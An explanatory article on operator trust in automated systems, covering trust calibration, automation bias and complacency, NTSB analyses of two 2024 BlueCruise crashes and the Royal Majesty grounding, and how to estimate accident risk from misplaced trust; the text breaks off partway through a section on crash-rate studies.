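# Operator trust in automated systems: its part in accidents and how verification can calibrate it

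## What operator trust and verification mean

Automated systems fly aircraft, steer cars, run chemical plants, flag suspicious medical scans and write software. Many have an operator who can step in when something goes wrong, such as a pilot, driver, controller, clinician or user of an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own). The operator cannot check everything the system does, and there would be little point in having it if she could. So she keeps deciding, mostly without much deliberation, when to let it act and when to check for herself. Those decisions depend partly on how much she trusts the system, which depends partly on what its developers tested and what they told her about the results.

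### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

John D. Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. An agent here is a person or an automated system that acts on someone's behalf. Uncertainty means the operator cannot fully predict what the system will do, and vulnerability means she stands to lose something if it fails. Researchers still use this definition, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on measuring trust in AI, adopts it almost word for word.

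Lee and See define trust as an attitude. Earlier scholars had variously defined it as an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, or the risky position itself. Lee and See distinguish these using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs produce attitudes, attitudes produce intentions and intentions produce behaviour. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system act, or accepting its output, without intervening.

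Operators' reliance on automation depends on more than trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to switch it on, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also matters. In one driving study that Lee and See review, a navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. People can also rely heavily on something they do not trust much. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews and think-aloud sessions in which students trusted human experts more than AI systems but turned to the AI more, because it was easy to reach and let them ask anonymously. Interviews with students cannot establish how common this is among pilots or plant controllers, but they do give a reason not to infer high trust from frequent use.

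Trustworthiness consists of properties of the system, such as competence and reliability. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of AI explanations for lay users, separates these properties from the user's psychological state. The vocabulary is not settled, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* uses "actual trust" for what most other writers call trustworthiness.

Trust can also match trustworthiness by luck, so *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a stricter condition from the automation literature, under which trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a driver trusts a lane-keeping system because its display looks well made. Her trust may happen to be at the right level today, but if a software update makes the steering worse without changing the display, her trust won't fall.

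### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the automation can do. Lee and See graph it with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability along the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, which may lead the operator to rely on the system when she should not, and points below it represent distrust, which may lead her to reject good help.

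Resolution is how finely differences in trust track differences in capability. Suppose a system works 99% of the time by day and 90% of the time at night, and its operator trusts it equally at both times. It fails 10 times per thousand tasks by day and 100 times per thousand at night. If she works day and night equally, the average is 55 failures per thousand, and her trust may match that average exactly. But she then expects more than five times as many daytime failures as occur, and wastes effort looking for them, while expecting only about half the failures that occur at night. Her trust doesn't reflect the large difference in capability, and asking how much she trusts the system overall would not reveal the mismatch.

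Specificity concerns what the trust is about. With high functional specificity, an operator's trust differs between the parts and modes of a system. For example, she may trust an autopilot to hold altitude but doubt its handling of a landing. With high temporal specificity, her trust changes as the system's capability changes, including when the situation changes. The day-and-night system calls for both specificity and resolution. An operator who expects 10 failures per thousand by day and 20 after dark has noticed that the conditions matter, but her trust still has poor resolution because the true change is tenfold.

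Operators' trust can be quite functionally specific, meaning that they trust some parts of an automated system more than others. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. Lee and See add that the degree of specificity depends on what operators can see and what they are trying to do.

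### What trust rests on

Lee and See name three kinds of information that support trust: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its record, reliability and predictability. A driver relies on performance when she trusts a lane-keeping system because it has followed this road without trouble for six months. Process is how the automation works and whether its methods suit the situation. She relies on process when she trusts the system because she knows that its camera detects painted lines and that the lines here are fresh. Purpose is why the designers built the automation and whether the operator is using it as they intended. She relies on purpose when she trusts the system because she has read in the manual that it was designed for motorways and she is on one.

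The grounds support one another through inference. Because the driver knows about the camera, she can predict trouble on a road with worn paint before she has seen any. She could not have learned this from six months of good performance on one road. Trust that rests on several grounds tends to be more stable than trust that rests on only one, which can collapse quickly.

Trust can begin before an operator has seen how a system performs. A new operator has no history with the system, but she has usually been told what it is for. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, reading a description of the automation's purpose led operators to trust it highly before they had seen much of how it behaved. What an organisation tells operators at the start therefore affects their trust, and this information often draws on verification.

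### Misuse, disuse, complacency and automation bias

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard terms for inappropriate reliance on automation. Misuse is overreliance, in which operators use automation where it is not good enough or without monitoring it as much as it needs. Disuse is underreliance, in which operators neglect or reject automation that would have helped. They also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effects on operators.

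False alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. For example, an alarm might sound in 99% of dangerous situations and only 1% of safe ones. If one situation in a thousand is dangerous, then in 100,000 situations the alarm will sound for 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 999 of the 99,900 safe ones, so about ten in every eleven alarms are false. An operator who learns to ignore this alarm is right that it is usually false, but will also miss the real dangers it detects.

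Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its failure rate and the stakes call for. By this standard, an operator who rarely checks a system that almost never fails, and could do little harm if it did, may be dividing her attention sensibly. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Lee and See note that operators whose only job was to watch the automation caught almost all its failures. Researchers disagree about whether complacency explains missed failures or is only a name for them.

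Automation bias is the habit of following an automated cue instead of looking for evidence oneself. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Linda Skitka divides the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. In an error of commission, the operator follows the aid's instruction without verifying it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

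Skitka's team tested 80 undergraduates on a simulated flying task in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and reported positions on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for participants without it. The aid gave instructions that the instruments contradicted on another six events, and participants followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

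Participants with the aid did better overall despite the bias, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, against 84 for those without it. They also underestimated the aid's reliability, on average putting it at about 81% for announcing events and 82% for giving correct instructions, when both figures were 94%. An estimate of reliability is not quite the same as trust, but these participants overrelied on an aid they underrated, so excessive trust may not explain every case of overreliance. The participants were students with little to lose, and an aid that errs on 12 events in 100 is far worse than most operators would tolerate, so the error rates do not apply to a cockpit.

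### System verification and operator checking

Skitka's definition of a commission error uses "verifying" for a check the operator makes. Engineers mostly use the word for checks made before an operator uses the system, so the two activities need separate names.

System verification is the testing, analysis, proof and review by which developers or assessors show what a system does and where it fails. Operator checking is the operator's own verification of an output or behaviour during use, as when a driver looks at the road, a clinician reads the scan himself, or a user of an AI agent runs the code it has written. System verification can cover thousands of cases and take months, but it cannot include the particular case an operator will later face. Operator checking covers that case, usually in seconds and alongside other work.

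Engineering standards define verification more narrowly and pair it with validation. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) follows the quality standard ISO 9000 in defining verification as confirming, by objective evidence, that a system meets its specified requirements. NIST's entry on *validation* defines it as confirming that the system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. According to NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, verification proves by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements. Validation checks whether the product does its job in the intended environment, with tests under realistic or simulated conditions to judge how well it suits typical users.

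Suppose a pedestrian detector is required to find an adult at 50 metres in daylight. If it passes that test, verification in the narrow sense is complete. But if people will drive with it at night, only validation would reveal that the requirement doesn't cover how they will use it. Validation is also the more natural stage for finding out what operators come to believe about the system. A developer can therefore report truthfully that a system "passed verification" and still leave an operator with a false idea of what it can do.

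### From verification to a missed failure

The path from a developer's tests to a failure that nobody catches runs through five steps.

1. Developers and assessors verify the system. Their work covers some operating conditions (the speeds, places, lighting, inputs and tasks in which people may use the system) better than others.
2. Manuals, training and displays pass the results on, usually in simplified form, and operators learn from them what to expect.
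3. Those expectations shape trust. So does talk among colleagues: in one study in Lee and See's review, false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, and a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted the effect.
4. Trust affects how much the operator checks, together with workload, self-confidence and the time available.
5. When the system fails, her checking decides whether she catches the failure. If she does not, other safeguards or good fortune may still prevent an accident.

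The same steps apply to the day-and-night system, again with invented numbers. Its developers test it by day and report 99% reliability. The manual gives this figure but omits that it comes from daytime tests. The operator therefore expects 10 failures in a thousand outputs and checks one output in five. If her checks fall at random and each one exposes any failure present, she misses 8 failures in a thousand outputs by day. At night the system fails 100 times in a thousand, and she misses 80 because she still checks one output in five. The error came from the omission in the manual, not from dishonesty or laziness.

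Experience then feeds back into trust but only partly corrects it, because what the operator learns depends on what she checks. On the night shift she catches 20 failures in a thousand outputs and misses 80. Unless she learns of those 80 some other way, she may well conclude that the system is 98% reliable, when it is actually 90% reliable. Lee and See describe this loop, in which operators may monitor highly trusted automation less often and their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. Distrust can also sustain itself, because an operator who will not use a system gets little evidence that it has improved. This is especially true if the system acts directly, like a pump controller, and she can watch it work only by handing over control.

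Feedback also takes time to change trust. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation describes how trust changes after a fault. The simplest such equation is dT/dt = (P − T)/τ, where T is trust, P is the level that current performance supports and τ is a time constant. Trust changes quickly at first and then more slowly, closing about 63% of the remaining gap between T and P in each interval of length τ. In work on simulated process control, a time-series model of this sort accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. If the system's capability changes faster than trust can follow, as it might when a car enters a tunnel, trust based on experience alone will lag behind.

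Matching operators' trust to a system's performance can follow a set order. After an accident, the investigator asks whether misplaced trust contributed, and then how much of the overall risk comes from it. The next task is to find where gaps in verification have made trust too high or too low, and to determine how much trust the existing test evidence supports. Measurements of operators' trust can be interpreted only by comparison with that level. Where the two differ, the remedies are to show operators what the system can and cannot do, to train them, and to design checks they will actually carry out.

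## How to tell whether misplaced trust contributed to an accident

An accident investigator starts out knowing that the system failed and that the operator did not catch the failure. She has to work backwards to what the operator was doing, and then to why. Cars, ships and aircraft record some of what their operators do, but not how much the operators trust the system. She therefore has to infer trust from the operator's behaviour and later statements, and by ruling out other explanations.

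In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, attributed two crashes partly to overreliance on automation. The crashes happened eight days apart in 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary vehicle at more than 70 mph at night, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial driving automation, which steers and controls speed on certain mapped highways while the driver watches the road. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze, and the car gives an alert if the driver looks away for 5 seconds straight. The evidence for overreliance is much better in one crash than in the other.

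### San Antonio: the steps of the inference

On 24 February 2024, at 9:48 p.m., a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. A Honda CR-V was stopped ahead of him in the centre lane. His car hit it at 74.7 mph, killing the CR-V's driver.

The NTSB first ruled out the drivers' licensing, the mechanical condition of the Ford, the road, the weather and intoxication of the Ford driver, and found no evidence of fatigue. Some of these exclusions are less certain than others. The finding on intoxication rests on a police check at the scene, not a blood test, and investigators never obtained the records of the driver's second phone. A still image from 2 seconds before impact shows his left eye apparently closed and his right eye partly open, which might suggest drowsiness. But the image may have caught a blink, and the driver switched his gaze between the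 road and a screen five times in five seconds, which a man falling asleep is unlikely to do.

The next step was to show that an attentive driver could have reacted. The road gave a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, which the Ford covered in about 12 seconds. Street lamps lit all the lanes. Police video showed the Honda's hazard lights flashing after the crash, and a stretched bulb filament indicated that its brake or parking light was on at impact.

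Twelve seconds is an upper limit, because a driver who notices a car's tail lights early at night may realise only much later that the car has stopped. The main cue is that its image grows. For a car of width W approached at speed v, the image grows at a rate of about W/(vt²), where t is the time left before impact, so at 12 seconds it grows only one-sixteenth as fast as at 3 seconds.

By a rough calculation, the driver still had time to stop. Elsewhere in its report, the NTSB assumes braking at 1 g, with 0.2 seconds for the brakes to reach full force. It also cites a simulator study in which drivers took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard after a long glance inside the car. With those figures, a car at 74.7 mph needs about 430 feet to stop, including the distance it covers while the driver responds. He could have begun responding as late as 3.9 seconds before reaching the Honda,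 so he had about 8 seconds before that to recognise it. An ordinary driver may brake less hard, but this driver could also have changed lanes.

A woman ahead of him did change lanes. She estimated that she was driving at 65 to 70 mph when she came upon the Honda and moved right, faster than usual but without jerking the wheel. She saw the collision in her mirror 5 to 15 seconds later. Her account shows that a driver without automation could avoid the Honda, although she described it as a narrow escape and her case does not prove that most drivers would have managed it. The timing also suggests that her car had not been hiding the Honda from the Ford.

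The record of the driver's gaze is the strongest evidence in the case. BlueCruise alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact, each time after he had looked away for at least 5 seconds. By the second alert the Honda had been in view for about 4 seconds, and he had been looking elsewhere throughout. In the last 5 seconds he glanced at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and spent the rest of the time looking at the central screen. Those glances add up to 1 second, although another passage of the report puts the total at 0.4 seconds, the length of the longest single glance. The NTSB calculated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. He told police that he was following directions to a charging station and "saw a black thing, and that's about all", but told Ford's representatives that he had definitely been paying attention.

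Investigators also considered whether he understood the system. He had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, and he showed knowledge of BlueCruise when he talked to Ford. From this the NTSB concluded that inexperience was not a factor and that he had become complacent about a system whose limits he understood. The evidence that he understood its limits is thin. A driver can know that he must watch the road without knowing when the system will fail. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. The owner's manual does not specifically mention this, and he would not have learned it from thousands of uneventful miles.

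The claim that his distraction stemmed from overreliance has the weakest support. Drivers look at navigation screens in ordinary cars too. None of his last three looks at the screen exceeded 2 seconds, the maximum that US guidelines recommend for the design of in-car devices, so each might have seemed unremarkable in manual driving. The NTSB cites several studies in which drivers did more tasks unrelated to driving, or looked away for longer, with partial automation than without it. These studies make the claim plausible for drivers in general. To support it for this driver, investigators would have needed to compare his glances with BlueCruise on and off, but the module that recorded where he was looking stores data only when BlueCruise is on.

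### Philadelphia: too many sufficient causes

The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, in a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A 23-year-old woman's Mach-E, travelling at 72 mph where the limit was 45, hit a Hyundai Elantra stopped behind a disabled Toyota Prius. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius both died. The NTSB again found distraction "stemming from overreliance", but each step of that inference is less certain than in the first crash.

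Other explanations for this crash can't be ruled out, because the driver had been drinking. A hospital measured 0.126 g/dL of alcohol in her serum about three and a half hours after the crash. The NTSB divided this by 1.2 to convert it to a blood level, then added 0.01 to 0.025 g/dL for each hour since the crash. This gave 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL at the time of the crash, above the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. A blood sample also contained THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, but investigators could conclude little from it because nobody had documented when the sample was taken.

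She also had far less time. The curve and crest of the road gave her a clear view of at least 524 feet, or about 5 seconds at 71 mph. By the same stopping calculation, she had to begin responding 3.8 seconds before impact, which left little more than 1 second to recognise the hazard. At 45 mph she would have had nearly 8 seconds of view and needed 3.2 of them. She may have had less than 5 seconds, because a Hyundai Genesis ahead of her could have hidden the stopped cars until it swerved around them. The Ford's module had saved only 2 seconds of data about the traffic ahead, so investigators couldn't tell when the Genesis changed lanes. The Genesis driver avoided the stopped cars but lost control and hit the barriers. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time to act. That judgment assumes a lower speed as well as attention, so it doesn't establish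 what a sober, attentive driver could have done at 72 mph.

The gaze record is not much help either. The camera classified her as looking through the windscreen throughout the last 5 seconds. A still image shows her holding a dark object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel, where Ford's system could classify looking at it as looking at the road. The car had alerted her 26 seconds before impact because she was looking away. The NTSB inferred that she was holding the phone in a way that avoided further alerts, and treated this as a sign of overreliance. She may have been avoiding alerts, but people also hold phones there because it is comfortable. Her phone records show no call or text at the moment of impact, and investigators could not examine the phone for other uses.

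There is also no good evidence of what she believed about BlueCruise. NTSB investigators interviewed neither driver, but the San Antonio driver had discussed the system with Ford. The Philadelphia driver gave only a short account to state police, in which she said that the car was in "auto drive". The car's registered owner shared her surname, and investigators could not establish how much experience she had with it. The NTSB report later states that unfamiliarity was not a factor in either crash, but it offers no evidence for this in the Philadelphia case.

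The driver did not monitor the road well enough, and in that sense she overrelied on BlueCruise. But alcohol, speed and phone use could have caused the same crash in a car without automation. Trust may have made her more willing to pick up the phone or to drive after drinking, but the record gives no way to separate its effect from those of the other factors.

### The Royal Majesty: a day of missed checks

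Evidence about trust is better when more people rely on the automation for longer. In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston, ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The cable to its GPS antenna had come loose soon after departure, so the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed without correcting for wind and current. The autopilot steered by those estimates for about 34 hours.

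The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) lists the watch officers' overreliance on the automated bridge among the probable causes. Several officers stood watch during the voyage and none noticed the ship drifting off course, so one person's drunkenness or distraction is an unlikely explanation. They had hours to act, and the ship carried a working receiver for Loran-C, an independent radio navigation system. Comparing its position with the one the automated bridge was using would have exposed the error.

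The officers' handling of contrary evidence is an even stronger sign of misplaced trust. The chief officer expected to pass a buoy marking the approach to Boston, and when a different buoy appeared on radar in about the right place, he took it for that one. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had. He later explained that the GPS had shown the ship on track and that the radar might have failed to pick the buoy up. This comes close to direct evidence of trust, since he doubted the radar before he doubted the GPS.

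Even here, trust was only part of the explanation. The NTSB also blamed the training, the design of the bridge system and the procedures for using it. The receiver signalled its change of mode with a brief alarm and small letters on its display, so the officers had no clear sign that the GPS had failed and little reason to distrust it. They trusted it too much that day, but their trust may have been about right given their past experience with it.

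### Katy, Texas: the automation that was not in control

All of these inferences assume that the automation was in control. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 sped down a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and crashed through the brick wall of a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. In July the NTSB found that the driver had overridden the car's self-driving software by pressing the accelerator all the way down, the Associated Press reported in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). He had told police that the software was on, and that statement alone could have made the crash look like a case of too much trust in the car.

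A driver pressing the accelerator is not relying on the software, even if he doesn't mean to override it. Misplaced trust could still have played a part. He might have expected the car to brake for an obstacle anyway, or been confused about what the software was still controlling. He might equally have meant to press the brake. The pedal record can't show which of these happened, but it rules out the simplest explanation, that he sat back and let the software drive into the house.

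An operator's account of which mode the system was in is not enough, because the operator may be mistaken or may prefer to blame the machine. Investigators need a record of which functions were on and what the operator did with the controls, and they cannot always get one without the manufacturer's help. The NTSB said that without Ford's support, neither its own staff nor the police could have determined that the system was on in the BlueCruise cases.

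### Whether overreliance explains anything

Nobody measured how much either BlueCruise driver trusted the system. The NTSB defines overreliance by behaviour, as when a driver "uses an automated system without properly monitoring it" or uses it in situations it was not designed for. The San Antonio driver meets that definition regardless of how much he trusted BlueCruise. But if overreliance just means poor monitoring, it is circular to say that he failed to monitor the road because of overreliance.

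In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argue that complacency and several similar concepts replace one label with another instead of explaining the behaviour by breaking it down into measurable parts. They also argue that these concepts are hard to disprove, and that people apply them far beyond the situations in which they first made sense. Once the outcome is known, an investigator can nearly always find something the operator should have looked at, and call the failure to look at it complacency.

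Some crash investigations can be accused of circular reasoning. The NTSB says all its earlier investigations of crashes with partial automation found inattention or distraction stemming from overreliance. In one, a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on his phone. In others, investigators inferred disengagement from the driver's lack of response to an obvious hazard. If investigators infer complacency from a lack of response and then use complacency to explain that lack of response, no crash of this kind could count against the explanation.

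Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that missing a failure does not prove an operator was complacent. An operator with several things to watch cannot look at them all at once, so she will miss some failures even if she divides her attention perfectly. To show complacency, an investigator must first work out how often she should have looked, given how quickly the situation could change and how serious a miss would be, and then show that she looked less often.

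It isn't obvious what that norm should be for a driver. Ford tells drivers in its manual to keep their eyes on the road at all times, but drivers also have to check their mirrors, so by that standard they would all be complacent. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, has a more realistic figure in its requirements for driver monitoring. It counts a total of 10 seconds of looking away in any 30 as distraction, and the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20. But Euro NCAP chose that figure as a threshold for warnings, not as a measure of how best to divide attention.

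The stopping calculation suggests another norm. On that stretch of Interstate 10, a driver could look away for about 8 seconds, minus the time needed to recognise a stationary car, and still stop. The San Antonio driver's last three looks at the screen were all far shorter than this, but he never looked at the road for more than 0.4 seconds between them. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people shown brief road scenes missed obvious hazards 57% of the time when only 1% of scenes contained one. He would have met a norm based only on how often he looked up, so the norm must also cover how long each look at the road lasts. By the same calculation, the Philadelphia driver, travelling at 71 mph, could look away for little more than 1 second, so she needed to watch the road almost continuously.

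Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens answered the wider criticism in *Situation awareness, mental workload, and trust in automation* (2008). They argue that these concepts are more than labels for poor performance, because researchers can measure them separately from performance and use them to make testable predictions. For example, experimenters can vary an automated aid's reliability and see whether people's monitoring changes as predicted. Parasuraman and Manzey's later review describes an experiment in which air traffic controllers who missed a conflict had looked at the radar display less than those who detected it. Their eye movements are evidence of reduced monitoring that is separate from the miss itself.

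This answer works well in the laboratory but only partly in accident investigation. An experimenter can compare groups of people who use the same aid at different levels of reliability, whereas an investigator has one operator and one accident whose outcome she already knows. She can still use an independent measure of monitoring. The San Antonio gaze record would show poor monitoring even if the Honda had not been there, so the finding that the driver monitored the road too little is not inferred from the crash. The finding that he did so because he trusted BlueCruise too much still rests mainly on studies of other drivers. Skitka's students overrelied on an aid whose reliability they underestimated, so poor monitoring alone is weak evidence of high trust.

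Investigators can also make the opposite error and overlook misplaced trust. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018), whom the NTSB cites, studied drivers who had their eyes on the threat and their hands on the wheel but failed to act because they expected the car to deal with it. An investigator who looked only at gaze would have called those drivers attentive and might have missed their trust in the car.

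Whether misplaced trust contributed to an accident affects what should change afterward. A driver who wrongly believes that his car will stop for a stationary vehicle may drive differently once he learns that it won't. A driver who already knows this but looks at the map anyway is more likely to benefit from a better-placed display or an earlier alert.

### The evidence an attribution to trust needs

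To conclude that misplaced trust contributed to an accident, and not only that the operator monitored poorly, an investigator needs evidence that:

1. The automation was in control, according to recorded modes and control inputs as well as the operator's word.
2. The system could not reliably handle the situation, so that relying on it was a mistake.
3. An attentive operator would have had time to recognise the problem and act, at the actual speed and with the view and warnings available.
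4. The operator monitored less than a stated norm required, as measured by something other than the missed failure.
5. She monitored less, or intervened later, than she or similar operators do without the automation.
6. She expected the system to cope. Prompt interviews, her past use of it in similar conditions and her response to contrary evidence can all help to show this.
7. Alcohol, fatigue, an unrelated distraction or a misleading display would not explain her behaviour equally well.

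## How much accident risk comes from misplaced trust

An investigation can show that misplaced trust contributed to one accident without showing how many accidents it causes, or how many of them better-calibrated trust would prevent. To find out directly, researchers would have to measure operators' trust before any accident, record how long and in what conditions each operator then used the system, and count the accidents. They could then compare the accident rate per hour of use for operators who trusted the system more than it deserved with the rate for those whose trust was about right.

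Such a study would have to be very large. Suppose researchers divide drivers into two groups that cover the same distance, and that overtrust doubles the crash rate in one of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, they need about 65 crashes in total (4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 2)²). If drivers crash once per million miles with the system on, that takes 65 million miles, or 13,000 drivers each covering 5,000 miles. If the study counts only fatal crashes and these happen once per 100 million miles, it takes 6.5 billion miles. Counting near-crashes, which are more common, would allow a smaller study, but researchers would then have to show that the same behaviour leads to real crashes.

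Even a study of that size could mislead, because drivers who trust the automation most may also drive more at night or use it when they are tired. Researchers could avoid this by giving a random half of the drivers accurate information about the system and following both halves, provided the information changed the drivers' trust and little else.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a study linking operators' measured trust to their later crashes or near-crashes. Each kind of existing evidence has an important gap.

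| Evidence | Measures trust? | Measures exposure? | Counts real accidents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collections of accident reports | No | No | Yes |
| Crash rates of cars with and without automation | No | Miles driven, but not miles with the automation on | Yes |
| Manufacturers' crash reports to regulators | No | No | Yes, but incompletely |
| Laboratory experiments | Sometimes | Yes | No |

### Failure rate and missed failures

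Without a direct study, the best way to gauge the risk is to split it into two parts. If a system fails f times an hour and the operator misses a share m of those failures, f × m failures an hour go unrecovered.

Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 hours and its operator misses 20% of the failures. That gives 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002 unrecovered failures an hour. Engineers then improve the system so that it fails once in 10,000 hours, but the operator comes to trust it, checks it less and misses 80% of the failures. The rate still falls by more than half, to 0.0001 × 0.8 = 0.00008 an hour. If the engineers had only reduced failures to one in 2,500 hours and the operator had relaxed just as much, the rate would have risen to 0.0004 × 0.8 = 0.00032 an hour.

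If failures become k times rarer, the system is safer as long as the share the operator misses grows by a factor of less than k. For example, if misses rise from 20% to 80%, a system that used to fail once in 1,000 hours must now fail less than once in 4,000 hours to be safer. The harm from complacency is limited because nobody can miss more than 100% of the failures. An operator who starts by missing 20% can miss at most five times that share, so making failures more than five times rarer reduces unrecovered failures however complacent the operator becomes. The argument that highly reliable automation is dangerous because it makes operators complacent can therefore be true of a modest improvement in reliability, but not of a large one unless something else changes as well.

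Operators also tend to use a better system for longer and in harder conditions. An operator who used the original system for 1,000 hours a year could expect 0.2 unrecovered failures. If she used one ten times better for 4,000 hours a year, she could expect 0.32. Whether that is worse overall depends on how safely she would have done the work herself in the extra 3,000 hours.

Using averages can also understate the risk. Suppose a system runs for equal periods by day and at night. By day it fails once in 10,000 hours and the operator misses 10% of failures, while at night it fails 19 times in 10,000 hours and she misses 30%. Multiplying the average failure rate, 1 in 1,000 hours, by the average miss rate, 20%, gives 0.0002 missed failures an hour. The correct figure is 0.00029, because she misses a larger share of failures at night, when failures are more common. Anyone using the formula should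 apply it separately to each set of operating conditions, then add up the results, weighting each by its share of operating time.

Even an unrecovered failure may do little harm. In its report on the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB considered a car traveling at 74 mph whose emergency braking starts 146 feet from a stationary vehicle. The car would still hit the vehicle, but at about 39 mph. According to a study the NTSB cites, the chance of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph. So an estimate of harm needs at least one more factor, for how often other safeguards prevent the accident or make it less severe.

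Only some missed failures are due to misplaced trust. If m₀ is the share of failures that an operator with calibrated trust would miss, the risk from misplaced trust is f × (m − m₀). Suppose that with calibrated trust, the operator of the system that fails once in 10,000 hours would miss 50% of failures instead of 80%. Misplaced trust then accounts for 0.00003 of the 0.00008 unrecovered failures an hour, or three-eighths. Estimating that fraction for a real system requires knowing m₀, which is harder to observe than how often actual operators miss failures.

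The formula also covers only overreliance. An operator who rejects a system when it is right can cause an accident without any system failure, and that risk needs its own estimate.

### Accident collections

Past accidents are the obvious source of real numbers. Sheridan and Nadler (2006) collected cases for the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*. The abstract gives a total of 37 accidents, but the review lists 38 events, and some are hardly accidents, such as a confusing video-recorder remote control and an Olympic judge who typed the wrong score and could not change it.

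In their table of causes, Sheridan and Nadler name over-reliance on automation in two of the 38 events. One is the grounding of the Royal Majesty. The other is a 1985 China Airlines flight in which a Boeing 747 lost power in one engine near California. The autopilot countered the resulting roll while the pilot, hands off the controls, tried to work out what was wrong. He did not notice how much the autopilot was correcting. The aircraft eventually pitched down and its right wing dropped, and he regained control at 9,500 feet.

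Two out of 38 is about 5%, but that figure is almost useless for estimating how common overreliance is, because Sheridan and Nadler chose instructive events and did not try to draw a representative sample. The figure also depends on how they labelled each event. In 1972 the crew of a Lockheed L-1011 were busy with a landing-gear light, did not notice that the autopilot had stopped holding altitude, and flew into the Everglades. Two decades later the crew of an Airbus A300 apparently believed that the automatic throttle was controlling their speed when it had disengaged, and the aircraft stalled. Sheridan and Nadler attributed both events to automation that did not alert the pilots when its state changed. Someone else could reasonably add overreliance to both, which would double the count. In their account of the China Airlines flight, they blame fatigue, boredom, forgotten training and a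 lack of instrument indications, so a stricter reader might not count it as overreliance.

Other collections have the same problem. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has a list of aviation automation accidents that cites complacency and over-reliance in the 1984 accident to a Scandinavian Airlines DC-10 in New York. Sheridan and Nadler do not include this accident.

A larger and better-labelled collection of accident reports would still not show how often crews overrely on automation in ordinary flights, so it could not show how much overreliance raises the risk of an accident. Suppose investigators found overreliance in 30% of accident flights. If crews also overrely on automation in 30% of ordinary flights, overreliance is unrelated to accidents. If they do so in only 5% of ordinary flights, the odds of an accident are about eight times higher when they overrely.

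A US working group that reported on flight path management systems in 2013 came closer to solving this by examining observers' records of normal flights as well as accident and incident reports. It concluded that pilots sometimes rely too heavily on automation and hesitate to take over from it. But it did not compare the accident rates of crews who trusted the automation more and less, so its work is better evidence that overreliance happens in airline flying than of how many accidents it causes.

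Accident collections also contain cases that may involve too little trust. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed the air traffic controller's instruction instead of the opposite advice from their on-board collision-avoidance system. Sheridan and Nadler trace this partly to procedures. The crew may have trusted the system quite well but believed that the controller had the final say. If so, more trust in the system would not have helped.

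### Crash rates with and without partial automation

Road traffic has better data on distance driven, which is needed to calculate accident rates. In *Convenience or safety system*, Cicchino (2024), of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the US, compared cars that had partial driving automation with cars that had only crash-avoidance systems, which act briefly in an emergency. The cars were Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. She identified crashes from police reports in 17 states and estimated mileage from odometer readings. She counted only the types of crash that the automation seemed most likely to prevent, in which the car hit a vehicle ahead or drifted out of its lane.

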